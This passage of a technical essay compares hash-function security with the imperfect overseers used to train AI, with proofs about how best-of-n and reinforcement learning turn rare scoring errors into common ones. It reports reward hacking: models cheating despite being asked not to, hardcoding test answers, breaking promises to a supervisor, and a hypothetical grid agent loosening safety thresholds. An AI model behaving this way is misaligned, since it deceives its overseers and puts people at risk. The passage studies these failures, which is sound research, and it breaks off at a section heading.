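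Pope's main argument was that training normally has no intelligent adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the remaining 1%. In his view, an alignment method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training algorithm will not adapt to defeat it. He accepted that users try to trick deployed models and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but denied that the possibility of a misaligned AI makes training a well-aligned one adversarial.

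This objection attacks premise 1, or at least the idea that training searches for flaws as an attacker does. Garrabrant's point about optimization in general partly answers it, since sorting a million responses by score needs no adversary. How much of Pope's argument holds depends on whether the 99% refers to training runs or responses. If a method succeeds in 99 training runs out of 100, nothing makes the bad run more likely, unless developers carry out many runs and choose among them by a score that can rate the bad run too highly. If an overseer scores 99% of responses correctly, training is much more likely to find the other 1%, because it compares huge numbers of responses and favours those with the highest scores. Pope's example is about training runs, while premise 2 is mainly about responses.

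In a discussion of the essay, Pope added that stopping AI systems from gaming their specifications was the right problem to work on, and that researchers had already made enormous progress on it, mostly by starting from large pretrained models. Such a model has learned enough from its earlier data to generalize sensibly from limited feedback, whereas a less extensively trained one would learn a shortcut. This argument challenges premise 3. Even if an overseer makes many errors, a search that starts from a sensible policy may seldom find them. One reader answered that training is still a search through possible programs for one that does well on a given score and set of training data. The reader thought designers need a security mindset to choose the score and the data, even if the search has no intent to trick them.

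### Turner on aiming at the score

In essays from 2022, Alex Turner accepted the objection for one kind of AI system and rejected it for another. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he will care about. She can have an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or a "value-child", who cares about working hard.

At first the two behave alike. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. He therefore works less and hangs around the gym. If he became superintelligent, he would look for whatever argument or string of symbols made her give the highest possible rating. Value-child might also make plans that his mother overrates, or misjudge a plan himself. But he has no reason to look for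 such mistakes, and he has a reason to avoid them because they would lead to less hard work.

Turner thought a system like evaluation-child would defeat practically any overseer. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an overseer able to withstand a comparably intelligent system trying to fool it. But he insisted that using an overseer's scores in training does not by itself produce a system that tries to fool the overseer. The scores determine which habits of thought get strengthened in training, and a system rewarded for good work may come to care about the work rather than the scores.

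The distinction separates two searches that premise 1 treats as one. The training algorithm carries out the first by favouring high-scoring responses, whether or not they deserve their scores. Turner later acknowledged that language models often find unintended solutions, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests, but wrote that his argument had never been about those cases. The trained system itself carries out the second search, using everything it knows about its overseer. If Turner is right that ordinary training need not create this second search, premise 4 is weaker too, because training mostly finds errors that the policy comes across by chance.

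Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the point with Turner, doubted that value-child avoids the problem. Training might produce a child who cares about something close to hard work, such as taking on difficult challenges, and who signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Strong optimization would then exploit the mistake in the child's values instead of the mistake in the mother's ratings. Shah also disagreed with Turner's pessimism about overseers, arguing that an overseer doesn't have to be perfect if the system it scores cannot exploit its remaining errors. This argument also challenges premise 3, because it implies that the outcome depends on how the overseer's reliability compares with the system's abilities.

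Turner has since revised part of the argument. In 2022, he expected a system to form its goals before it knew that rewards existed. But language models learn about rewards from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now thinks it more likely that a system will pursue reward directly, though he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce such a system spontaneously. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that often reason about how people evaluate them and deliberately misbehave to get a high reward. In one test reported in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model hacked its reward 80% of the time, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt.

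A model may talk about reward without being guided by it, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader (their word for the overseer) change its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second. If the first used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

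They applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late stages, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the job without it. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty or finished work.

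In this run, more training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader would reward, which counts against the more hopeful reading of Turner's distinction. The results don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Whether the model did value reward for its own sake matters less for premise 1 than for Turner's theory of motivation, because a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards has a reason to exploit any grader error it knows about, whatever its further aims.

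## What kind of search real hash functions face

According to premise 1 of the objection, training searches overseers for flaws, whereas systems built on hash functions do not search those functions for flaws. A server that signs software updates indeed does not. But cryptanalysts spend years searching hash functions for flaws, and some systems search their own hash function as part of normal operation.

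### Passive in one process, searched in another

A component is passive in a process if nobody changes it once the process has begun and the process never compares the component's outputs on several possible inputs to decide which input to keep. The signing server meets both conditions. The scorer in best-of-n meets the first but not the second, and the scorer in reinforcement learning also fails the second.

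A function can be passive in one process and not in another. In Bitcoin and similar currencies, miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that gives a value below some threshold when hashed together with the block. If one hash value in a trillion is low enough, the miner has to try about a trillion numbers, and the one that works goes into the ledger. Honest miners are therefore searching the hash function much as best-of-n searches a reward model. The low hash value is a proxy for work done, and a miner who found a shortcut would be paid without doing the work, as in reward hacking.

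Premise 1 therefore does not always hold, even among systems built on a hash function. It holds for those that hash whatever they are given, such as signature schemes and password files.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 lost collision resistance

MD5 failed gradually. Turner and Chen (2011), in *MD5 and HMAC-MD5 Security Considerations*, date the first warning to 1993, when researchers described a weaker kind of collision in MD5's compression function. This function mixes each block of a message into the running state. In 1996, another researcher found a collision in the function, but only by choosing the starting state, which MD5 fixes. The first collisions between whole messages came in 2004, and two years later a notebook computer could find one in about a minute.

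SHA-1 has a similar design, and Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* explains how the attacks on it work. SHA-1 mixes each 512-bit block into a 160-bit state in 80 steps. An attacker takes two blocks that differ in a few chosen bits and looks for the most probable path the difference could follow through the steps. By choosing the message carefully, the attacker can make the first sixteen or so steps follow this path with little computation, and then tries many messages until the remaining steps follow it by chance. The first pair of blocks leaves a small, known difference in the state, which a second pair cancels by producing the opposite difference.

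This would not work on a random oracle, where a near miss doesn't help find a hit. SHA-1 allowed partial progress. Blind search for a collision takes about 2⁸⁰ steps with 160-bit outputs. The first theoretical attack, in 2004, needed an estimated 2⁶⁹, and Leurent and Peyrin reduced that to about 2⁶¹, some 450,000 times less work than blind search.

An ordinary collision gives the attacker little control over what the two messages say. In a *chosen-prefix collision*, the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes endings that make the hash values match. Leurent and Peyrin produced the first one for SHA-1 by renting 900 graphics cards for two months for $75,000. They used it to make two identity certificates with the same hash value, one carrying a victim's name and the other the attacker's name and picture. If a third party signs the attacker's certificate, the signature is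 also valid on the one with the victim's name.

Criminals and spies can use such attacks too. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) reported that the makers of the targeted malware Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate for signing code on recent versions of Windows. Researchers had published the first MD5 collisions eight years earlier.

Hash functions therefore face determined searches, and some fail. But the searches took a long time, and users had plenty of warning. Thirteen years passed between the first theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first collision, and NIST deprecated the function in the meantime. A collision also doesn't affect most users until an attacker uses it against them. MD5, for example, still gives a usable checksum for a file that nobody has tampered with.

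### Proofs of false statements

Some attacks need no search, because the attacker can build the hash function into the input. In many proof systems, a prover commits to a claim about a computation, a verifier asks random questions, and a prover who lied will almost certainly give a wrong answer. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the live verifier. The prover hashes the conversation so far and uses the hash value as the next question, so anyone can check the finished proof later. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover can't predict the question before committing to the claim.

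In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a widely studied proof system of this kind, whichever hash function its designers choose. Their attack uses a computation that itself runs the hash function. In simplified form, suppose the prover claims that a polynomial is zero everywhere, and the verifier checks this at one point out of 2¹²⁸. The polynomial x − a is zero only at a, so checking a random point would almost certainly expose the false claim. But a program that can run the hash function can compute the point r that the verifier will check and output x − r. This polynomial is zero at r, so the false proof passes. They also showed that any program can be rewritten as one that computes the same function but for which a prover can "prove" any output.

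Like the trapped signature scheme of Canetti and colleagues, the attack needs no weakness in the hash function except that programs can compute it. That scheme was deliberately absurd, but people use this kind of proof system in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), Bruce Schneier still calls the situations in the attack "highly contrived", but accepts that the result rules out any general proof of security for Fiat–Shamir.

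The hash function in this attack never changes, but somebody, normally an outside attacker, chooses the statement to suit its outputs. If a system generated many programs itself and kept those whose proofs passed, the hash function's outputs would affect which programs were kept, and the system might end up keeping proofs of false statements without anybody intending it.

### Attackers who prepare in advance

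Random-oracle proofs account for search. A typical theorem holds for every attacker who makes at most a certain number of queries, even if each query depends on all the earlier answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm that used the oracle's answers as rewards would be one of these attackers, so the same bound would apply. Training would not help it, because the answers to old queries carry no information about the answers to new ones. A perfect overseer also withstands any amount of search, since it has no errors to find. Optimization pressure is therefore harmless in both idealized proofs and becomes dangerous only when a real hash function or overseer replaces the ideal one.

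The standard random-oracle model leaves out attackers who study the function before the system exists. *Random Oracles and Auxiliary Input* (Unruh, 2007) shows this with collisions. A fixed hash function has collisions, so an attacker might start with one already written down and need no queries. In the model, whatever the attacker knows at the start is independent of the oracle, so a proof can show that collisions are hard to find even for an attacker who starts with stored information, which cannot be true of any fixed hash function.

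Unruh's solution lets the attacker's notes depend on the whole function but limits their length. *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a two-stage attack. The first attacker reads the function's entire table, with no limit on computing time, and writes S bits of advice. The second receives the advice and can make T queries.

Password thieves do something similar with *rainbow tables*, which they compute in advance and reuse. If there are N possible passwords, trying them all takes N steps. Rainbow tables build on Hellman's method, which lets a thief store a table of about N^(2/3) entries and then recover a password in about N^(2/3) steps. For 2⁴⁸ passwords, or about 280 trillion, the number of entries and the number of steps are both around four billion.

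Advice is hard to handle in a proof because it could depend on the table in any way. Unruh proved that one can replace the advice by fixing the function's values at P inputs and leaving the rest random, with an error of at most roughly √(ST/P). With S = 2³⁰, T = 2⁴⁰ and P = 2⁸⁰, the error is about 3%. Unruh conjectured that the error could be far smaller, but Dodis, Guo and Katz showed in 2017 that no general method can reduce it below about ST/P, which is 0.1% in this example. Coretti and colleagues then achieved an error of about ST/P.

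The proof also suggests which schemes are vulnerable. Unruh's intuition was that a scheme fails if the reason for its failure fits into a few table entries. A collision takes up only two entries, whereas a few memorized entries barely help someone invert the hash value of a fresh random input. An overseer may well be vulnerable in the same way as collision resistance. If a reward model overrates a certain phrase whatever the prompt, the phrase takes very little space to store, and a policy can use it repeatedly.

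In the usual defence, the designer waits until the attacker has finished preparing, then chooses a random public string, called a *salt*, and adds it to every input. Dodis, Guo and Katz proved that a salt as long as the secret restores the standard model's level of security for inverting a hash value and several other tasks. Salting helps less with collisions in functions that process messages block by block, as SHA-256 does. Coretti and colleagues showed that, even with a salt, every such function with 256-bit outputs has a collision finder of size about 2⁸⁵, whereas blind search takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The result doesn't require anyone to know how to build this finder, because the model puts no limit on preparation. Coretti, Dodis and Guo (2018), in *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models*, derived bounds of this kind for the constructions behind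 SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3. Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, still describe the standard model as too optimistic about prepared attackers.

Salts work because the attacker has to prepare before the designer chooses the salt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy has no such limit, because it keeps adapting to the same overseer that scores it.

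### A hash function with planted errors

A sabotaged hash function is more like a flawed overseer. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers a supplier who takes a random oracle and changes its output on a negligible fraction of inputs, too few for testing to find. For instance, the function might work normally unless the input begins with a secret string z, in which case it returns the rest of the input. Suppose a server stores ρ, the hash of the administrator's password. A supplier who has seen ρ can log in by typing z followed by ρ as the password, because the function then returns ρ.

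Russell and colleagues have a repair. After the supplier delivers the function, the user picks random strings r₁, …, r_ℓ and publishes them. The user then replaces the function with

h_R(x) = h₀( h₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ … ⊕ h_ℓ(x ⊕ r_ℓ) ),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and h₀ to h_ℓ are versions of the supplied function that behave like separate random oracles except where the supplier has changed them.

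A single shift by r₁ would not be enough. If the supplier planted an error at m, they could submit m ⊕ r₁, and the shift would turn it back into m. Two shifts can also fail. The supplier can make h₁ return wrong values whenever the first half of its input is a certain string, and h₂ whenever the second half is, then choose the two halves of x to trigger both errors. With enough terms, x has too few bits to trigger an error in every one, and one correct, independent term makes the combined value random. Russell and colleagues proved that the repaired function behaves like a random oracle against any attacker with a limited number of queries, including the supplier. *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited* (2021) found the proof in the 2018 version incomplete and supplied a new one. The 2024 version also fills the gaps.

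So a component with rare, malicious and undetectable errors can be made safe even against the person who planted them. This supports the localization argument in cryptography, but the repair relies on features that overseers lack. Hashing a randomly shifted input works as well as hashing the original because the scheme only needs a random-looking value. A reward model can't judge an essay by scoring random strings. The theorem also assumes that errors are extremely rare, whereas a reward model may make them often.

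### Public scrutiny and automated search

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 resists attack. People trust it because experts have tried and failed to break it. Khovratovich (2026), in *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026*, uses the SHA-3 competition as the model case. NIST received 64 designs, admitted 51 to the first round, 14 to the second and 5 to the final, and chose one. Researchers found collisions and preimages in many of the designs within months of their publication.

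Poseidon, a newer hash function designed for use inside proof systems, has a shorter record, so the Ethereum Foundation is paying researchers to attack it. The programme's budget is over $1.5 million, including $512,000 for a full collision, in which seven output numbers match. In April 2026 someone claimed $32,000 for matching three of them. Two months earlier, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich had reduced the safety margin of Poseidon2, a more efficient variant, without breaking its recommended version. The programme switched its bounties to the original design.

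Khovratovich's conditions for confidence are that researchers have tried many kinds of attack, the best people in the field have taken part, and the security claim is precise enough for a failure to be unambiguous. Overseers do badly on the last condition. Anyone can verify a collision by hashing two strings, but to show that a reward model has overrated an essay, someone has to know how good the essay is. A reward model that developers retrain for each new system also has no time to build a record like SHA-256's.

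AI systems are now used in this search too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported results against several components, only two of which are hash functions.

| Component | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Signature scheme | Work to recover the key cut from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Block cipher | Attack 200 to 800 times faster |
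| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Block cipher | Key recovered in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Salsa20 | Stream cipher | Gain of less than tenfold |
| Poseidon | Hash function | Gain of less than tenfold |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | Gain of less than tenfold |

HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a new standard. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack that needs 67 million times less work on the smallest version. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody had shown that one could be found in practice. The AES attack is impractical because it requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found it in a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it.

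The hash functions held up much better than HAWK, although Anthropic called those experiments preliminary and expects to improve on them. SHA-1 is also a poor test of whether good hash functions can withstand AI, because people had already broken its collision resistance.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods, did not name the algorithms, and urged a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Those standards replace older public-key encryption and signature schemes, not hash functions such as SHA-256, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes. Such a weakness could break full domain hash signatures even if the hash function has no flaw.

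### A corrected premise 1

Premise 1 should therefore read: Outsiders search hash functions for flaws, usually over years, and what they find enters a system only if an attacker puts it there. In training, the developers' own procedure searches the overseer in every run, and the developers deploy what the search produces.

AI is making outside searches easier and more frequent, so the difference in frequency may shrink, but the difference in what people deploy would remain. If a cryptanalyst found a collision in SHA-256 tomorrow, the update server would keep signing the same files while its designers looked for a replacement. By contrast, if reinforcement learning finds a response that the reward model overrates, users may soon receive others like it. Mining is the exception among the hash-based systems discussed here, because its participants also search on every run and put the winning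 input directly into the ledger.

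## How selection makes rare overseer errors common

In Garrabrant's bell-curve example from *Optimization Amplifies*, a single number exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. The largest of 10,000 numbers exceeds 4 about 27% of the time, the largest of 100,000 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million almost always. According to premise 2 of the objection, search makes an overseer's rare errors common in the same way. This isn't true of every overseer, and some short proofs show when it is.

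### Measuring optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a procedure selects outputs or policies for a high score. For best-of-n, the obvious measure is n. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of n in terms of ranks. A response's rank, u, is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank. The rank of the best of n responses has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. With n = 64, the selected response has a 47% chance of being in the top 1% of scores.

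Reinforcement learning doesn't pick from a fixed number of candidates, so researchers need a measure that works for any policy. They usually use *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the new policy π and the base policy π₀ give to each output y:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The ratio is the factor by which training has multiplied an output's probability, and KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If training eliminates half of the base policy's responses and doubles the probability of each of the others, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

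For best-of-n, the factor at rank u is nuⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over selected responses is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 8.2 nats for n = 10,000 and 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, with a reward that favours one of them. The true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the n candidates,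 as with most long answers.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL than best-of-n for the same change in reward. A policy's KL can grow a lot through changes that don't affect its reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

### An overseer that is slightly wrong everywhere

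Suppose the proxy reward never differs from the gold reward by more than e. Let A be the output with the highest proxy reward and B the one with the highest gold reward.

1. A's gold reward is at least its proxy reward minus e.
2. A's proxy reward is at least as high as B's.
3. B's proxy reward is at least its gold reward minus e.

So A is at most 2e worse than B. For example, with e = 0.5, the overseer might give 8.5 to both an answer that deserves a 9 and one that deserves an 8. If the search returns the second, it loses one point, which is the most it can lose. The same argument works for policies, with expected reward in place of reward. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (2025) uses a version of it to show that best-of-n still picks one of the best candidates if every error is smaller than half the gap between them and the next best.

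The bound is the same whether the search considers ten candidates or a trillion, so optimization pressure by itself does not make an overseer's errors harmful. But e has to be the largest error on any output the search could reach, and developers normally measure the average error on a sample.

Two overseers with the same mean squared error can expose a search to very different losses. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. One overseer is off by 0.001 on every response. The other is exactly right except on one response in a million, where it gives a 1 to something that deserves a 0. Both have a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶. The search can lose at most 0.002 with the first overseer, but it can lose the entire reward with the second.

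*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much protection a low average error gives. If the overseer's mean squared error on the base policy's responses is ε², its errors can lower best-of-n's performance by about √(nε²). Best-of-n multiplies no response's probability by more than n, so it raises the mean squared error to at most nε². Taking the square root converts this to an error on the original scale. With ε² = 10⁻⁶, the loss can be up to about 0.1 when n is 10,000 and 1, the whole scale, when n is a million.

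Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows at roughly this rate. These cases depend on responses that the base policy rarely gives and the overseer badly misjudges. Their bound has another term that shrinks as n grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. An intermediate n is therefore often best.

### Rare errors under best-of-n

Let d be the probability that the base policy gives a response on which the overseer makes a serious error. Best-of-n can return such a response only if there is one among the n candidates. Each candidate has probability d of being one, so best-of-n returns one with probability at most nd.

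If d is one in a million and n is 10,000, the probability is at most 1%. If n is ten million, nd is 10, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The candidates will then include about ten errors on average, and if the overseer scores those errors above everything else, best-of-n will select one about 99.995% of the time. For an overseer that misjudges 1% of responses, the bound gives no guarantee once n reaches 100.

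Gui and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that tests with a smaller n can miss a defect. For example, suppose a response's gold reward equals its rank u, except that the highest-scoring 0.01% of responses have a gold reward of 0.

| n | Chance of selecting a worthless response | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
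| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A developer who tried n = 10 and then n = 100 would see a clear improvement and might reasonably try n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues proved that if two overseers differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the results of best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of rewards. In the table, δ is 0.0001, so a developer who tests only n far below 10,000 can hardly distinguish this overseer from one without the defect. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of responses they have tested.

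Developers could try to measure d directly. If they check m random responses and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that d is below 3/m. Showing that d is below one in a million would take three million checks by somebody more reliable than the overseer. To keep the risk at 1% with ten million candidates, d would have to be below one in a billion, which would take three billion checks.

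The nd bound counts every serious error, but selection favours only errors that overrate a response. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this distinction for overseers that either pass or fail an answer. If such an overseer fails some good answers but never passes a bad one, developers can compensate by drawing more candidates, but this doesn't help if bad answers pass. Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and the overseer passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers that pass will be wrong, however large n is.

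This case is milder than premise 2 suggests. The overseer gives all passing answers the same score, so the share of errors levels off at about half. With graded scores, errors can outrank every good answer and their share can approach 100%.

### Rare errors under a KL budget

Reinforcement learning can multiply an output's probability by far more than any practical n. Suppose a policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, and let p be the probability that the policy produces an output the overseer misjudges. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives a two-step proof of an upper bound on p.

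1. Sort the outputs into errors and everything else, and ignore all other differences between them. This cannot increase the KL divergence, so p log(p/d) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − d)) is at most K.
2. That expression is at least p log(1/d) − log 2, because p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never below −log 2.

Therefore,

p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/d).

With d at one in a million, log(1/d) is 13.8. Best-of-10,000 has a KL divergence of 8.2 nats and selects an error at most 1% of the time. For an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence, the limit on the error rate is (8.2 + 0.7)/13.8, or about 64%. A policy that produces errors 64% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy comes very close to this limit, since its KL divergence is almost exactly 8.2 nats. At 15.1 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-ten-million, the formula gives more than 100%, so there is again no guarantee.

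A limit on KL divergence constrains only the average logarithm of the factors by which a policy multiplies output probabilities, so it allows a very large factor on a very small set of outputs. This explains the gap between 1% and 64%. Best-of-10,000 multiplies no output's probability by more than 10,000, while the arbitrary policy multiplies the probability of errors by 640,000 and reduces the probability of everything else by about two-thirds. Quantilizers, a proposed kind of AI system, limit the factor for every output.

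Other ways of measuring distance can rank the same two policies differently. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when the best-of-n and base policies swap places in the KL formula, the bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 9,990 nats for n = 10,000. By this measure, the policy that produces errors 64% of the time is about 1 nat from the base policy, and a developer can't infer the error rate from either number.

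Developers often use a penalty instead of a fixed budget. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a policy that maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward minus its KL divergence from a starting policy, and interprets λ as optimization pressure. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting policy's probability of each output by e^(λr), where r is the output's proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

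Suppose all outputs score the same except the one-in-a-million errors, which score one point higher. When the optimization pressure λ is 10, these errors make up about 2% of the policy's outputs. They make up 55% at λ = 14 and 99.8% at λ = 20.

The benefits of more pressure grow much more slowly. If the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues proved that a policy with KL divergence K can raise its expected gold reward by at most σ√(2K). That is about 4σ for 8.2 nats and 5.7σ for 16.4 nats. Doubling the budget therefore raises the maximum gain by 41%, but it also removes the 64% limit on errors.

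### The same bound for a random oracle

The random-oracle bound on the probability of finding a preimage after q queries, q/2²⁵⁶, has the same form as the best-of-n bound nd, with n = q and d = 2⁻²⁵⁶. After 2⁸⁰ queries, the probability is at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁵³.

Bad inputs are far more common for an imperfect overseer than for a random oracle. Ten million draws are enough to find an error that occurs once in a million responses, but the same number of queries to a random oracle would find a preimage with probability about 10⁻⁷⁰.

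The random-oracle bound also holds for attackers who adapt their queries to earlier answers. *Some observations on the theory of cryptographic hash functions* (Stinson, 2001) proves that the obvious trial-and-error methods are optimal in the random oracle model for the hash problems it studies. *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of preimage resistance that treats the attacker as an unknown program with a limited number of queries.

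The nd bound for best-of-n assumes that all n candidates come from the base policy. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption after its first update, because it uses the scores of earlier responses to change the policy that generates later ones. If those scores carry information about where the overseer errs, training can find the errors with far fewer than 1/d responses.

A real hash function can also have structure that helps a search. Leurent and Nguyen exploited such structure in a preimage attack on one of Bellare and Rogaway's constructions. The random-oracle bound holds for any search against an ideal function, but not for searches that exploit flaws in a real one.

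### Three imagined overseers

Imagine three overseers that grade essays from 0 to 20.

This overseer is slightly wrong on every essay, by at most half a point. The policy it scores highest is therefore at most one point worse than the best policy, regardless of the training method or how long training lasts.

An overseer can be badly wrong on a rare set of essays that training can reach step by step. For example, suppose an overseer gives one point for each of twenty features, such as a confident opening or a quotation from an expert. Each feature is harmless alone, but an essay with all twenty is worthless. The base policy includes each feature independently half the time, so about one essay in a million has all twenty. Best-of-1,000 would return such an essay at most 0.1% of the time.

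Reinforcement learning can learn to produce worthless essays with all twenty features without first finding one. Essays with a confident opening, for example, score one point higher on average than essays without one, and a thousand scored essays are more than enough to detect this difference for every feature. Training can then make each feature more common. Once each one appears in 97% of essays, 54% of essays have all twenty, and the policy's KL divergence from where it started is 11.2 nats. Best-of-n with the same KL divergence would use about 190,000 candidates and return a worthless essay at most 18% of the time.

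An example from Marklund and colleagues could work in the same way. They describe a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. An agent could loosen them a little at a time and score better after each change, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew. An agent that acted at random would probably do little damage, because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

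**Wrong only on preimages.** The developers choose a 256-bit value at random. Their overseer grades every essay correctly, except that it gives a 20 to any essay whose last line hashes to that value. In the worst case, this overseer is as bad as the one that counts features, because a nonsense essay can get full marks. The highest-scoring policy might write only nonsense essays of this kind. The 2e bound is useless here because e is 20 points.

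Yet training will almost certainly never find the error if the hash function behaves like a random oracle. An essay whose last line almost matches gets no extra credit, so training can't use its score to get closer to a match. After 2⁸⁰ essays, far more than any developer could generate, the chance of having found a preimage is still at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶.

The KL bound doesn't account for this, because KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the base policy, not how hard the policy is to find. For this overseer, d is about 2⁻²⁵⁶ and log(1/d) is 177 nats, so the bound allows a policy with a KL divergence of 8.2 nats to produce the error 5% of the time. Such a policy exists, with a preimage stored in its parameters, but nobody knows how to train it without first finding the preimage.

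Marklund and colleagues define a related concept, the *attainability* of an outcome, as the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about in the actual environment. Their definition puts no limit on computing time, so the preimage essay counts as fully attainable. This suits their study of extremely capable agents, but it leaves out the difficulty of computing a preimage, which protects this overseer.

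So whether a rare error becomes common depends on how easy it is to find as well as on how much pressure training applies. How easy it is to find also depends on what the policy has learned. If the developers had made their 256-bit value by hashing a password, and the password appeared in the policy's training data, the policy could end an essay with the value on the first try. This would make d much larger even with the same overseer.

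Reward models are probably more like the overseer that counts features than like the one with the hash value. They usually give similar scores to similar responses, so a badly overrated response is likely to be close to others that the model overrates slightly, and training can reach it through them. Automatic tests can be closer to the hash example, since a program that almost produces the expected output may get no credit. But the policy often doesn't have to search for the expected output, because it is short or sits in a file that the policy can read.

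## Experiments on training against imperfect overseers

According to premise 3 of the objection, real overseers have harmful errors that search finds. Proofs about selection can't settle this, because it depends on where a particular overseer errs and whether training can reach those errors. To test it, researchers have to optimize against actual overseers and check the results by a better standard.

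The gold-and-proxy set-up from 2022 does this. It amounts to a direct experiment on instantiation, with the gold model as the ideal overseer and the proxies as its replacements. Selecting by the gold reward itself could never lower the expected gold reward, so any fall must come from the difference between the proxy and the gold model. The location claim is therefore true by design. The experiment measures how much optimization it takes to reach the proxy's errors, which bears on the difficulty claim, and how much gold reward the policy then loses, which bears on the damage claim.

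### How the gold reward rises and falls

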